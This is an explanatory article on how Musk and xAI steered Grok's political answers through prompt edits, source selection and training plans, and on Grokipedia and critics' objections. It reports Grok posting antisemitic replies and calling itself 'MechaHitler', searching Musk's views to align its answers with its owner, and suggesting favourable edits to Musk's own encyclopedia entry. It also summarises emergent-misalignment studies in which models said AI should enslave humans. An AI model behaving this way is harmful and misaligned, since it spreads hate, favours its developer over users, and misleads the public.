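# Elon Musk's interventions in Grok's political answers and values

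## What Musk said about Grok and what his company changed

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it in its own app and on X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk also owns. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, and people often do this to check whether a claim is true. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and the business has since released models under the name SpaceXAI, including Grok 4.6, which Hall (2026) covered in August in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*.

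*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes Grok, which launched in November 2023, as Musk's alternative to competitors he considered left-leaning. He accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of building "woke AI" and called Grok a "maximally truth-seeking AI", according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He also likes the word "based", internet slang for being true to oneself, which the far right has adopted as an opposite of "woke".

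Grok's answers did not always match Musk's views. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about "woke" answers from Grok, Musk replied, according to TechCentral, that the internet, on which xAI had trained it, was "overrun with woke nonsense". In May 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Grok's answers still often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

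### Where a chatbot's politics can be altered

A developer who dislikes a chatbot's political answers can change its weights, its system prompt or the sources it searches. These changes differ considerably in how quickly they can be made and how much of them outsiders can see.

Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, requires further training, which Read calls resource-intensive and expensive in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi quotes an AI researcher who posts as roon and estimates that shifting a model's politics well would take something like thousands of carefully written sample answers to touchy questions. Nobody outside the company can inspect such a change directly, but outsiders can compare how the old and new versions answer the same questions, or rely on the developer's technical documents. xAI had released none for Grok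 4 by mid-July 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

The system prompt is far quicker to alter. It is a set of instructions in plain English that the company puts before every conversation, and the model processes them together with the user's question. An engineer can rewrite a line within minutes, without retraining the model. The effects can be large and hard to foresee. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that one sentence is enough to transform a chatbot's responses. The prompt is also the easiest part of a chatbot to inspect, provided the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it on request. Grok's users have had both kinds of access, but neither has been complete.

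Grok may also search the web and X before answering and compose its reply from the results, so the choice and ranking of sources can slant an answer even when the model's weights and prompt stay the same. Such a shift can take minutes, and it can happen without any decision at the company if people on X start posting different things. Outsiders can read the citations but can't see the rules for choosing them.

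### Two edits that xAI disowned: February and May 2025

In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, X users asked the chatbot who was the biggest spreader of misinformation and read the reasoning it displayed. The reasoning cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had been naming Musk in its answers, and xAI had just patched another answer, which said that he and Trump both deserved the death penalty.

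Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its chief engineer, confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Babuschkin was a senior subordinate of Musk, and xAI did not name the employee, so his denial does not rule out a personal order from Musk. By February 24 the old behavior had returned, and Grok's answer to Nolan's questions was that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

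At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the @grok account's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary, HBO Max's new name and a video of a cat with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that the country's white farmers are victims of an organized campaign of killing. The edit forced the topic on Grok but did not fully control what Grok posted about it. The reply about the baseball player called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it.

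xAI ignored reporters for more than a day. It then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. It named nobody. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* attributes the edit to a staffer acting alone, which fits xAI's account but adds no name to it. Platformer pointed out that Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white people there, and shared several more the day after the incident. That shows an interest in the subject and nothing about an order. Whether he had any part in the edit is unknown. One of Grok's own replies, to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, contained what purported to be the altered text, but chatbots regularly invent such details about themselves.

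xAI promised to block employees from editing Grok's system prompt without review, staff a monitoring team around the clock, and publish the system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to The Verge's report, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, few other major developers had made their system prompts public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the text described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. From then on, outsiders could tell to the minute when the prompt changed, as long as xAI posted the change.

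Some of Grok's bad answers don't trace back to an edit. In the same month, Grok posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Verge saw no obvious prompting behind the post.

### July 4 to 12, 2025

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence and proposed having it rewrite the whole body of human knowledge. On July 4, he posted, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and said users should notice a difference.

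When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok said yes, cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and spoke of "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for government. It told another user that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and that critics connect this with progressive themes in films. But xAI's changes had not made Grok consistently favor Trump and Musk. Over the same weekend, it blamed their cuts to the weather services for some of the deaths in that week's floods in Texas.

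The published prompt had not changed when these answers began. One user Zvi quotes inferred that the search sources were the cause, and the answer on the Democrats did rely heavily on a single think tank. Zvi took no position on whether this was deliberate steering or careless selection of sources. Further training or an unpublished change to the prompt could also explain the answers. Musk had publicly claimed credit for an improvement but did not say what it was.

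xAI added new instructions for Grok on GitHub on Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time. The Verge printed them in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. For questions on current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told Grok to find sources from all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without repeating this to the user. It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as they were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, thought these instructions were more aggressive than the ones from May. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who interviewed him, wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. The timing, two days after Musk's announcement, suggests that he wanted them.

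On Tuesday, July 8, Grok's public replies turned openly antisemitic. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had insulted children who died in the floods, and Grok responded with remarks about people with Jewish surnames in "extreme leftist activism". Asked which historical figure could best deal with such "anti-white hate", it answered Adolf Hitler. In other replies, it called itself "MechaHitler" and described camps as an effective measure. xAI switched off Grok's public replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.

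Musk's explanation the next day was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On Saturday, July 12, xAI apologized for "horrific behavior", as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported, and gave a technical account, of which the web page *Groks instructies* keeps a copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to xAI, an update to the code around @grok brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the instructions and watched whether the bad replies went away, and they settled on three lines as the cause:

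- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, the lines together led Grok to put agreement with the thread above its core values, and to answer hateful posts with more hateful posts. The company deleted the lines, rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt. It said the underlying model was unrelated to the problem, and it did not blame the "politically incorrect" line of July 6.

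This explanation is specific and fairly believable for July 8, but it cannot explain the whole week, because Grok's replies about Jewish studio executives came before the July 7 update. Read suspected that new or modified training data had contributed, along with a badly phrased prompt. xAI's account rules out a role for training data, and outsiders have no way to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating that public collection by hand, and two months after promising openness it blamed a text it had never published.

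That weekend, a user complained that the latest Grok still accepted, among other things, that human activity drives climate change. Musk replied with a sigh that his attempts to make Grok less of a "woke libtard cuck" too easily turned it into "mechahitler". *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), a Techdirt article openly hostile to Musk, reports the exchange and treats his post as proof that he was training his chatbot to reject reality. The post hardly proves that, but it is further evidence of his personal role, because he describes adjusting Grok's politics as something he himself was trying to do. No xAI statement about rogue employees or old code goes as far.

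xAI kept editing in the meantime. It withdrew the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt of Grok 3, apparently because of the Hitler posts, while the same line stood in the prompt of the newly released Grok 4. On July 11 it told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on July 15, as The Decoder relates, it brought back an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers. By July 11 the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to a New York Times questionnaire to the right, in the newspaper's words as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes them.

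### The answer that Musk promised to fix

The clearest link between a complaint by Musk and a changed answer also dates from 2025. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer to the same question was low fertility rates, which Musk has long worried about. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports this in the introduction to an interview with Kate Conger, who covered the story for The New York Times.

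In this case, Musk publicly stated his intention before Grok's answer changed. The step in between is undocumented. No message to an engineer has been published, and no known line of the prompt mentions fertility. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on different tries, so a single pair of answers would usually be weak evidence of a deliberate change, but this pair is stronger evidence because Musk had announced the correction the night before.

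### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. It is a reasoning model, which works through a question in steps and displays them, and users soon found Musk's name among the steps. The data scientist Jeremy Howard put a question about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the response concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

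In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription and repeating the experiment. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. The steps Grok displayed included a search of X for posts by Musk containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

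The news agency AFP saw the same behavior when it asked Grok whether people should colonize Mars. In another case, Grok weighed a candidate's proposal for a $30 minimum wage against "Elon's vision" in a response about New York's mayoral election. But AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that most answers made no reference to Musk. When one user asked the Israel question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok gave a long reply with a table of arguments for both sides.

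The evidence suggests that Grok was not instructed to consult Musk's views. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and search instructions, it printed both. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt called for sources that represent all parties. Willison guessed that Grok searches for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because the prompt says xAI built it and the model associates xAI with Musk. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. Techdirt called it deliberate deception, citing a security researcher's impression that Grok was hiding the searches, but in Willison's test they were visible to anyone who expanded the list of steps.

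xAI's own account, which Willison (2025) reproduced on July 15, agrees with his guess. The model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion. Since it also has the information that it is xAI's product, it searches for what xAI or Musk has said on the topic, so as to align itself with the company. No order from Musk appears anywhere in this story, and xAI treated the result as a fault.

xAI could change Grok's prompt more quickly than its weights. On July 13, according to The Decoder, the company added a comment to the prompt saying that forming preferences from its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In the meantime, new instructions told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When users had asked Grok 4 for its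 surname, which it doesn't have, it had searched the web and found the MechaHitler jokes. xAI now told it that on questions about its own identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted".

### 2026

In February 2026 xAI began releasing a test version of Grok 4.20, and Musk promoted it for its politics. "Grok 4.20 is BASED," he posted, adding that it was the only AI that did not equivocate about whether America is on stolen land. In his screenshots Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude concluded that it is, and Google's Gemini called the question complex. He also shared a post in which the four chatbots were asked for a yes or no on whether President Trump is racist. Grok again answered "No", and the other three gave no one-word answer. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that its rivals had been "lobotomized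 by the woke mind virus".

In 2025 users had discovered the edits and xAI had explained them away. Now Musk and xAI promoted the answers as a selling point, and the spokesperson called the model "engineered". The screenshots are a handful of examples that admirers picked, and they don't show whether xAI got these answers through training, the prompt or the choice of sources. Musk plainly approved of the answers, but it is unknown whether he asked for any of them.

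In February Musk boasted that Grok was "based", but by June he had changed his description, replying "Grok is balanced" to a newspaper's test of chatbots' politics. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless one considers "based" answers balanced, as Musk perhaps does.

When Grok 4.6 came out in August, Hall saw a company repairing its chatbot's reputation, but the dispute over Musk's influence continued. Vice President JD Vance had warned that AI developers would work their own politics into their chatbots' answers. On December 5, Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, mocked him for perhaps exempting Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". "Caught" fits the fertility answer, which Musk publicly promised to change, but it is too strong for the edits of February and May 2025, because his involvement is denied in one case and unknown in the other.

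## Musk's case for correcting Grok, and the plan to rewrite its training text

Musk thinks Grok's answers were unsound to begin with, so he sees his changes as corrections rather than interference. A language model learns from vast amounts of text, much of it written by journalists, academics and Wikipedia volunteers. If those writers lean left, the model picks up their emphases and their trust in certain sources, even though nobody at the developer chose them. On this view, an uncorrected model isn't neutral, and a developer who leaves it alone is accepting the slant of the people who wrote its training text.

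There is some evidence for the premise. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found in 2024 that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians in more positive terms than right-leaning ones. The institute called this "suggestive". But in a December 2024 post that Musk Watch quotes, Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the main reason for Grok's biased answers was ChatGPT output that had got into its training data. If he was right, xAI needed to filter that output out more than it needed to correct newspaper text.

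Musk also considers the slant dangerous. At a technology conference in May 2024, he said other developers' models "are not maximally truth-seeking" and were "pandering to political correctness". *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI* (Perkins, 2024) gives a sympathetic account of the remarks. The reasoning is that a model trained to put the acceptable answer before the true one may do so on any subject, including ones where mistakes can be fatal. Some rival models have put acceptability before accuracy. When Google and Meta tried to make the images from their generators more diverse, the results included Black founding fathers and multiracial Nazis, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*. In July 2026 Musk was still calling a new model, Grok 4.5, "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

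Musk also argues that every developer shapes its model's values and that he does it openly. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter, partly agrees. She told Axios that other companies are already having these conversations and that Musk is "just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud".

Musk is open about his aims, but xAI is much less open about its methods. Business Insider, not xAI, revealed that the company had told the people who label its training data to be wary of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI has sued to block it (Simpson, 2026), arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries.

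### The exchange on political violence

On June 17, 2025, a pseudonymous political account on X said that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. Another user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly" and named the January 2021 Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. It added that left-wing violence was rising but was less lethal and often aimed at property. Grok cited "reports like Reuters and GAO" (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress) for the deaths. It also warned that reporting might be biased and that definitions of violence vary.

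Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media ..." Three days earlier, a gunman had killed the Democratic legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in Minnesota. Within hours of the news, Musk had posted that "the far left is murderously violent". Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) notes that the suspect's list of targets contained only Democrats.

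Someone then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk. Grok said it did not fully agree and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, against 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. It attributed the figures to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and a study in the scientific journal PNAS. In *'Major Fail'*, Serrano also quotes Grok's statement that the analysis "relies on academic and think tank data, not media narratives". If that is so, Musk's argument has to justify distrusting universities and research institutes as well as newspapers.

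Grok's figures are genuine but old. Grok presented them in June 2025 as a count of violence since 2016, but The Washington Post had published the same four numbers in April 2021, using CSIS data that began in 2015 and included foiled plots. The figures show about four times as many right-wing incidents as left-wing ones, and nearly five times as many deaths. They give little support to the claim that left-wing violence is less lethal, because there were 0.34 deaths per right-wing incident and 0.29 per left-wing incident. The El Paso shooting accounts for about a quarter of the right-wing deaths.

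The comparison also depends on the period chosen. Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'* defended Grok by citing a 2020 CSIS report that attributed nearly 60 percent of attacks and plots since 1994 to the right and 25 percent to the left. In September 2025, CSIS reported that left-wing attacks had outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of that year, for the first time in more than three decades, although right-wing attackers had killed far more people over the previous ten years.

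The result can also change with what is counted. These are counts of terrorist attacks and plots, so they leave out most of the arson and looting of summer 2020. A measure of property damage might well put the left ahead. Comparing only left and right leaves out jihadists, such as the man who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

Musk didn't name a definition, period or dataset that would make Grok's answer false. The evidence on attacks and deaths since 2016 was against him. He could fairly have complained that Grok used outdated figures with the wrong starting year and didn't explain what they counted.

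### The plan of June 2025

On Friday, June 20, Musk also objected to Grok's sources. Grok had cited Media Matters, a progressive watchdog he was suing, and Rolling Stone when criticizing Catturd, a popular pro-Trump account. Musk told the chatbot, "Your sourcing is terrible," and promised an update within the week. *Elon Musk vows to update Grok*, a report in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, took this to mean immediate retraining, but a week would be a much more realistic timeline for changing the prompt or the choice of search sources.

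Musk then announced that xAI would use Grok 3.5, a coming model with "advanced reasoning" that he thought of calling Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason was that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage".

Several hours later Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* describes both posts. The replies included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories. Musk did not say in his request who would decide which replies were factual.

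Musk explained the rewriting in more detail on the All-In podcast in September. Grok takes a page, for example from Wikipedia, and identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then rewrites the page, removing the falsehoods, correcting the half-truths and adding the missing context. According to Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Musk said the method also applies to books, PDFs and websites, and takes a great deal of computing power.

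### What rewriting can correct

Developers already rewrite training text routinely. Meta says it reformats data and trains on synthetic data (text generated by models), and Kumar (2025), in *'Too much garbage'*, describes Grok 3 as trained on synthetic data too. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model restate web pages in cleaner styles, such as that of an encyclopedia, and found that adding these versions to the training text made training about three times faster. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 that a model trained once on ten rewordings of a text answered 29 percent of questions correctly on a factual quiz, compared with 24 percent for a model trained ten times on the original.

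But these methods change the wording and keep the facts. Moonshot compared the rewritten passages with the originals to make sure that the meaning had survived. Musk wants the meaning to change wherever the original is wrong, so he needs another way to tell a correction from a new error. xAI could check a sum, a date or a piece of code against a source outside the model, but checking a contested political claim is much harder.

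If Grok 3.5 had come across a page stating that right-wing attackers have killed more Americans than left-wing ones since 2016, it would probably have judged the statement true, as Grok did twice on June 17, because it had learned from the same uncorrected text. The next model would then have learned the answer that Musk called false. To get a different result, xAI would have had to tell Grok 3.5 which sources to rely on or what to conclude, so the correction would have come from whoever wrote that instruction. Musk had hinted at his own preference in February 2025, when he posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called most legacy media "garbage" and praised X for "raw, unfiltered news", as Columbia Journalism Review reported.

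Grok could also have improved the page without taking a side, by keeping the count and adding the starting year, the definition of an incident and the categories the count left out. That would fit Musk's phrase about missing information and is probably the best use of his idea, though it would not have given him the answer he wanted.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made the best-known objection. He called the plan "straight out of 1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel about a ruling party that falsifies old records to control what people believe. Marcus argues that most models give similar, middle-of-the-road answers, perhaps with a slight liberal bias, because their developers train them on much the same internet data. By his account, Musk couldn't get Grok to share Musk's beliefs that way, so he decided to change the data. Marcus expects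 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to try to shape people's beliefs through their models as well.

Musk's defenders can answer that Orwell's party destroyed the originals, whereas xAI would alter only its own copy, and competitors would keep training on the original newspapers and studies. A raw copy of the internet isn't a faithful record of history either, and every developer filters it. This reply works better against the charge of rewriting history than against the worry about readers.

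Someone who asks Grok to check a post doesn't see the original passage or the rewritten one, and can't know what the model deleted. xAI could address much of that concern by publishing the changes.

Marcus also doubted the plan would work. He wrote that there is too much text to correct by hand, that automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and that a model trained on altered text might do worse on other tests.

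### Whether xAI carried it out

No public evidence shows that xAI has trained a Grok model on a rewritten corpus. Musk planned for Grok 4 to do the rewriting, so a later model would have been the first to train on the result. Grok 4 came out 18 days after Musk's call for divisive facts. xAI released it without technical documents, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

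Later documents give a little more detail about the training data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the sources of the pretraining data, which are public data, third-party data and data generated internally. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, the EU's AI Act required the company to publish a summary for Grok 4.5. The July version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names publicly available internet content as the primary source and mentions synthetic data for "targeted training objectives". The August revision, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), adds that these objectives include filling gaps where specialized data is scarce. Neither version mentions correcting existing text.

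Grok 4.5 therefore seems unlikely to have been trained on Grok's version of the internet in place of the original, though its "internally generated" data could include some rewritten pages. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes Musk's June 2026 description of the model, in which he singles out added data from the coding assistant Cursor. Hong reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (2026) that by August Musk was telling SpaceX employees they would be Grok's "parents" because it would train on company data.

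### Grokipedia

The closest visible product of this idea is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. According to PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else is public on the internet. This is the June plan on a smaller scale, with the text written for people to read. xAI's training summaries don't mention Grokipedia.

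*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared almost the whole site, copied within days, with Wikipedia. About 56 percent of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. On a measure that compares the meaning of short passages, these articles were on average 90 percent similar to the Wikipedia versions, and the others were 77 percent similar. Some passages were identical, including their typing errors. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics had changed more than the rest.

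Grok had also changed the sources. Mainstream news outlets made up 29 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites, compared with 40 of Wikipedia's, while academic sites made up 19, compared with two. That shift fits Musk's distrust of the press. But 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, nine times Wikipedia's share. Musk might not trust those editors' judgment, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same decline in quality using ratings that combine the judgments of outside experts.

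When the model chooses its own sources, it can rely on bad ones. One Grokipedia entry originally stated that researcher Renée DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta calls this a fabrication and traces it to a commentator she considers a crank.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. At first, it typically decided within about three minutes. Grok also suggests changes itself, and these made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70 percent it accepted from people. On January 31, 2026, a day after the US government released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mention Musk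 several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never appeared in them.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report that they noticed suggestions that had waited for more than six weeks, so they tested the system by submitting an easy correction, that SpaceX had gone public in June. It stayed in the queue, along with the same suggestion from other users. DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found that no decisions had been made in the previous three months and about 13,000 suggestions were waiting.

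Factual corrections made up 97 percent of the submissions, and Grok had earlier approved about three-quarters of such corrections, so spam doesn't explain the halt. DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes in their text, so xAI did not seem to be quietly updating the articles. The public log is unreliable too. After a mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted edits as rejected, even where the article appeared to have kept the change. As of August 2026, DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

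## The critics' case that one owner should not set a model's values

Musk's critics think no single person should decide how a chatbot with millions of users answers political questions, even someone who is right about the media and whose corrections are accurate. They argue that a model that follows its owner serves the owner's interests, that political steering has side effects, that chatbots can change people's opinions without their noticing, and that nobody at the company can overrule Musk.

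### Whose wishes a model should follow

AI researchers use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people want, but the term doesn't specify which people. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind study, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) consider four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it favors one party at undue cost to another, for example the developer over the user. By that standard, a Grok that reliably gave Musk's opinions would be misaligned even though it was well controlled. Someone who asks it about threats to civilization presumably wants to know what the evidence supports, and Musk's worry about birth rates isn't evidence. xAI accepted a version of this point when it treated Grok 4's searches for Musk's views as a fault.

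When Grok's answers contradict Musk's view of the facts, as they did over political violence, Musk decides which is right. In those cases, he can't answer the critics just by saying that he wants Grok to follow the truth rather than him.

Musk's better reply is that at every laboratory, too, a few unelected people write the rules. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is more than 20,000 words long, and its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works for the company. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. It posts dated versions and a log of changes online.

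Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. In both cases the company's staff decided what to do with the responses.

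The reply is right about who holds the power, but the companies use it differently. Anthropic and OpenAI write general rules, give reasons for many of them and publish them, so users can compare an answer with the rule that should have produced it. Musk has often reacted on X to a single answer he disliked. xAI's published prompts also contain rules, but these are short and mostly come without reasons. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, though the company could delete that passage at any time.

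### Side effects of steering

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, is suing the company for firing him. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers blame Grok's MechaHitler posts of July 2025 on "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the model. They allege that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject whatever he considered "woke", and that xAI reprogrammed Grok without fixing the underlying bias.

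Kim and xAI agree that instructions caused the posts but disagree about why the instructions were there. xAI said an update had accidentally restored discarded text. Even on that account, the three lines xAI blamed had effects far beyond their wording, since none of them mentioned Jews or Hitler.

Researchers have found a similar spread of bad behavior after training, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without disclosing them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The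 code was just as insecure, so the apparent intent behind it seems to have made the difference.

The damage is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The side effects may therefore depend partly on the starting model, so a change that was harmless in one model could do damage in the next.

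Emergent misalignment is only a possible parallel to Grok's behavior in July 2025, since xAI ruled out the underlying model as a cause and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. Some evidence suggests that text in a prompt can have a comparable effect. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) put 64 examples of narrowly bad answers before a question, without any training, and got broadly misaligned answers between 2 and 17 percent of the time. However, xAI's three lines were instructions about style, not examples of bad behavior.

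A defender of Musk can fairly say that this is an argument for testing and has little to do with who owns the company. OpenAI has no single owner, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Musk's ownership matters here mainly because it affects the schedule. If he publicly promises to fix an answer by morning, his engineers have only one night to check what else the fix will change.

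### How much a chatbot can persuade

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, warn that the people who control chatbots could gain "disproportionate influence over public discourse". They point out that small shifts in framing or emphasis can alter readers' opinions unnoticed. Grok's audience is large enough for this to matter. Its features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 89 million in December, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public.

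The best evidence that chatbots can persuade voters comes from two papers published in December 2025. For the Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025. Each person chatted with a model told to argue for one of the leading candidates. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in earlier American elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

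The other paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in Science. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models to test what made a model more persuasive. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and a better prompt by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. xAI controls both Grok's training and its prompts.

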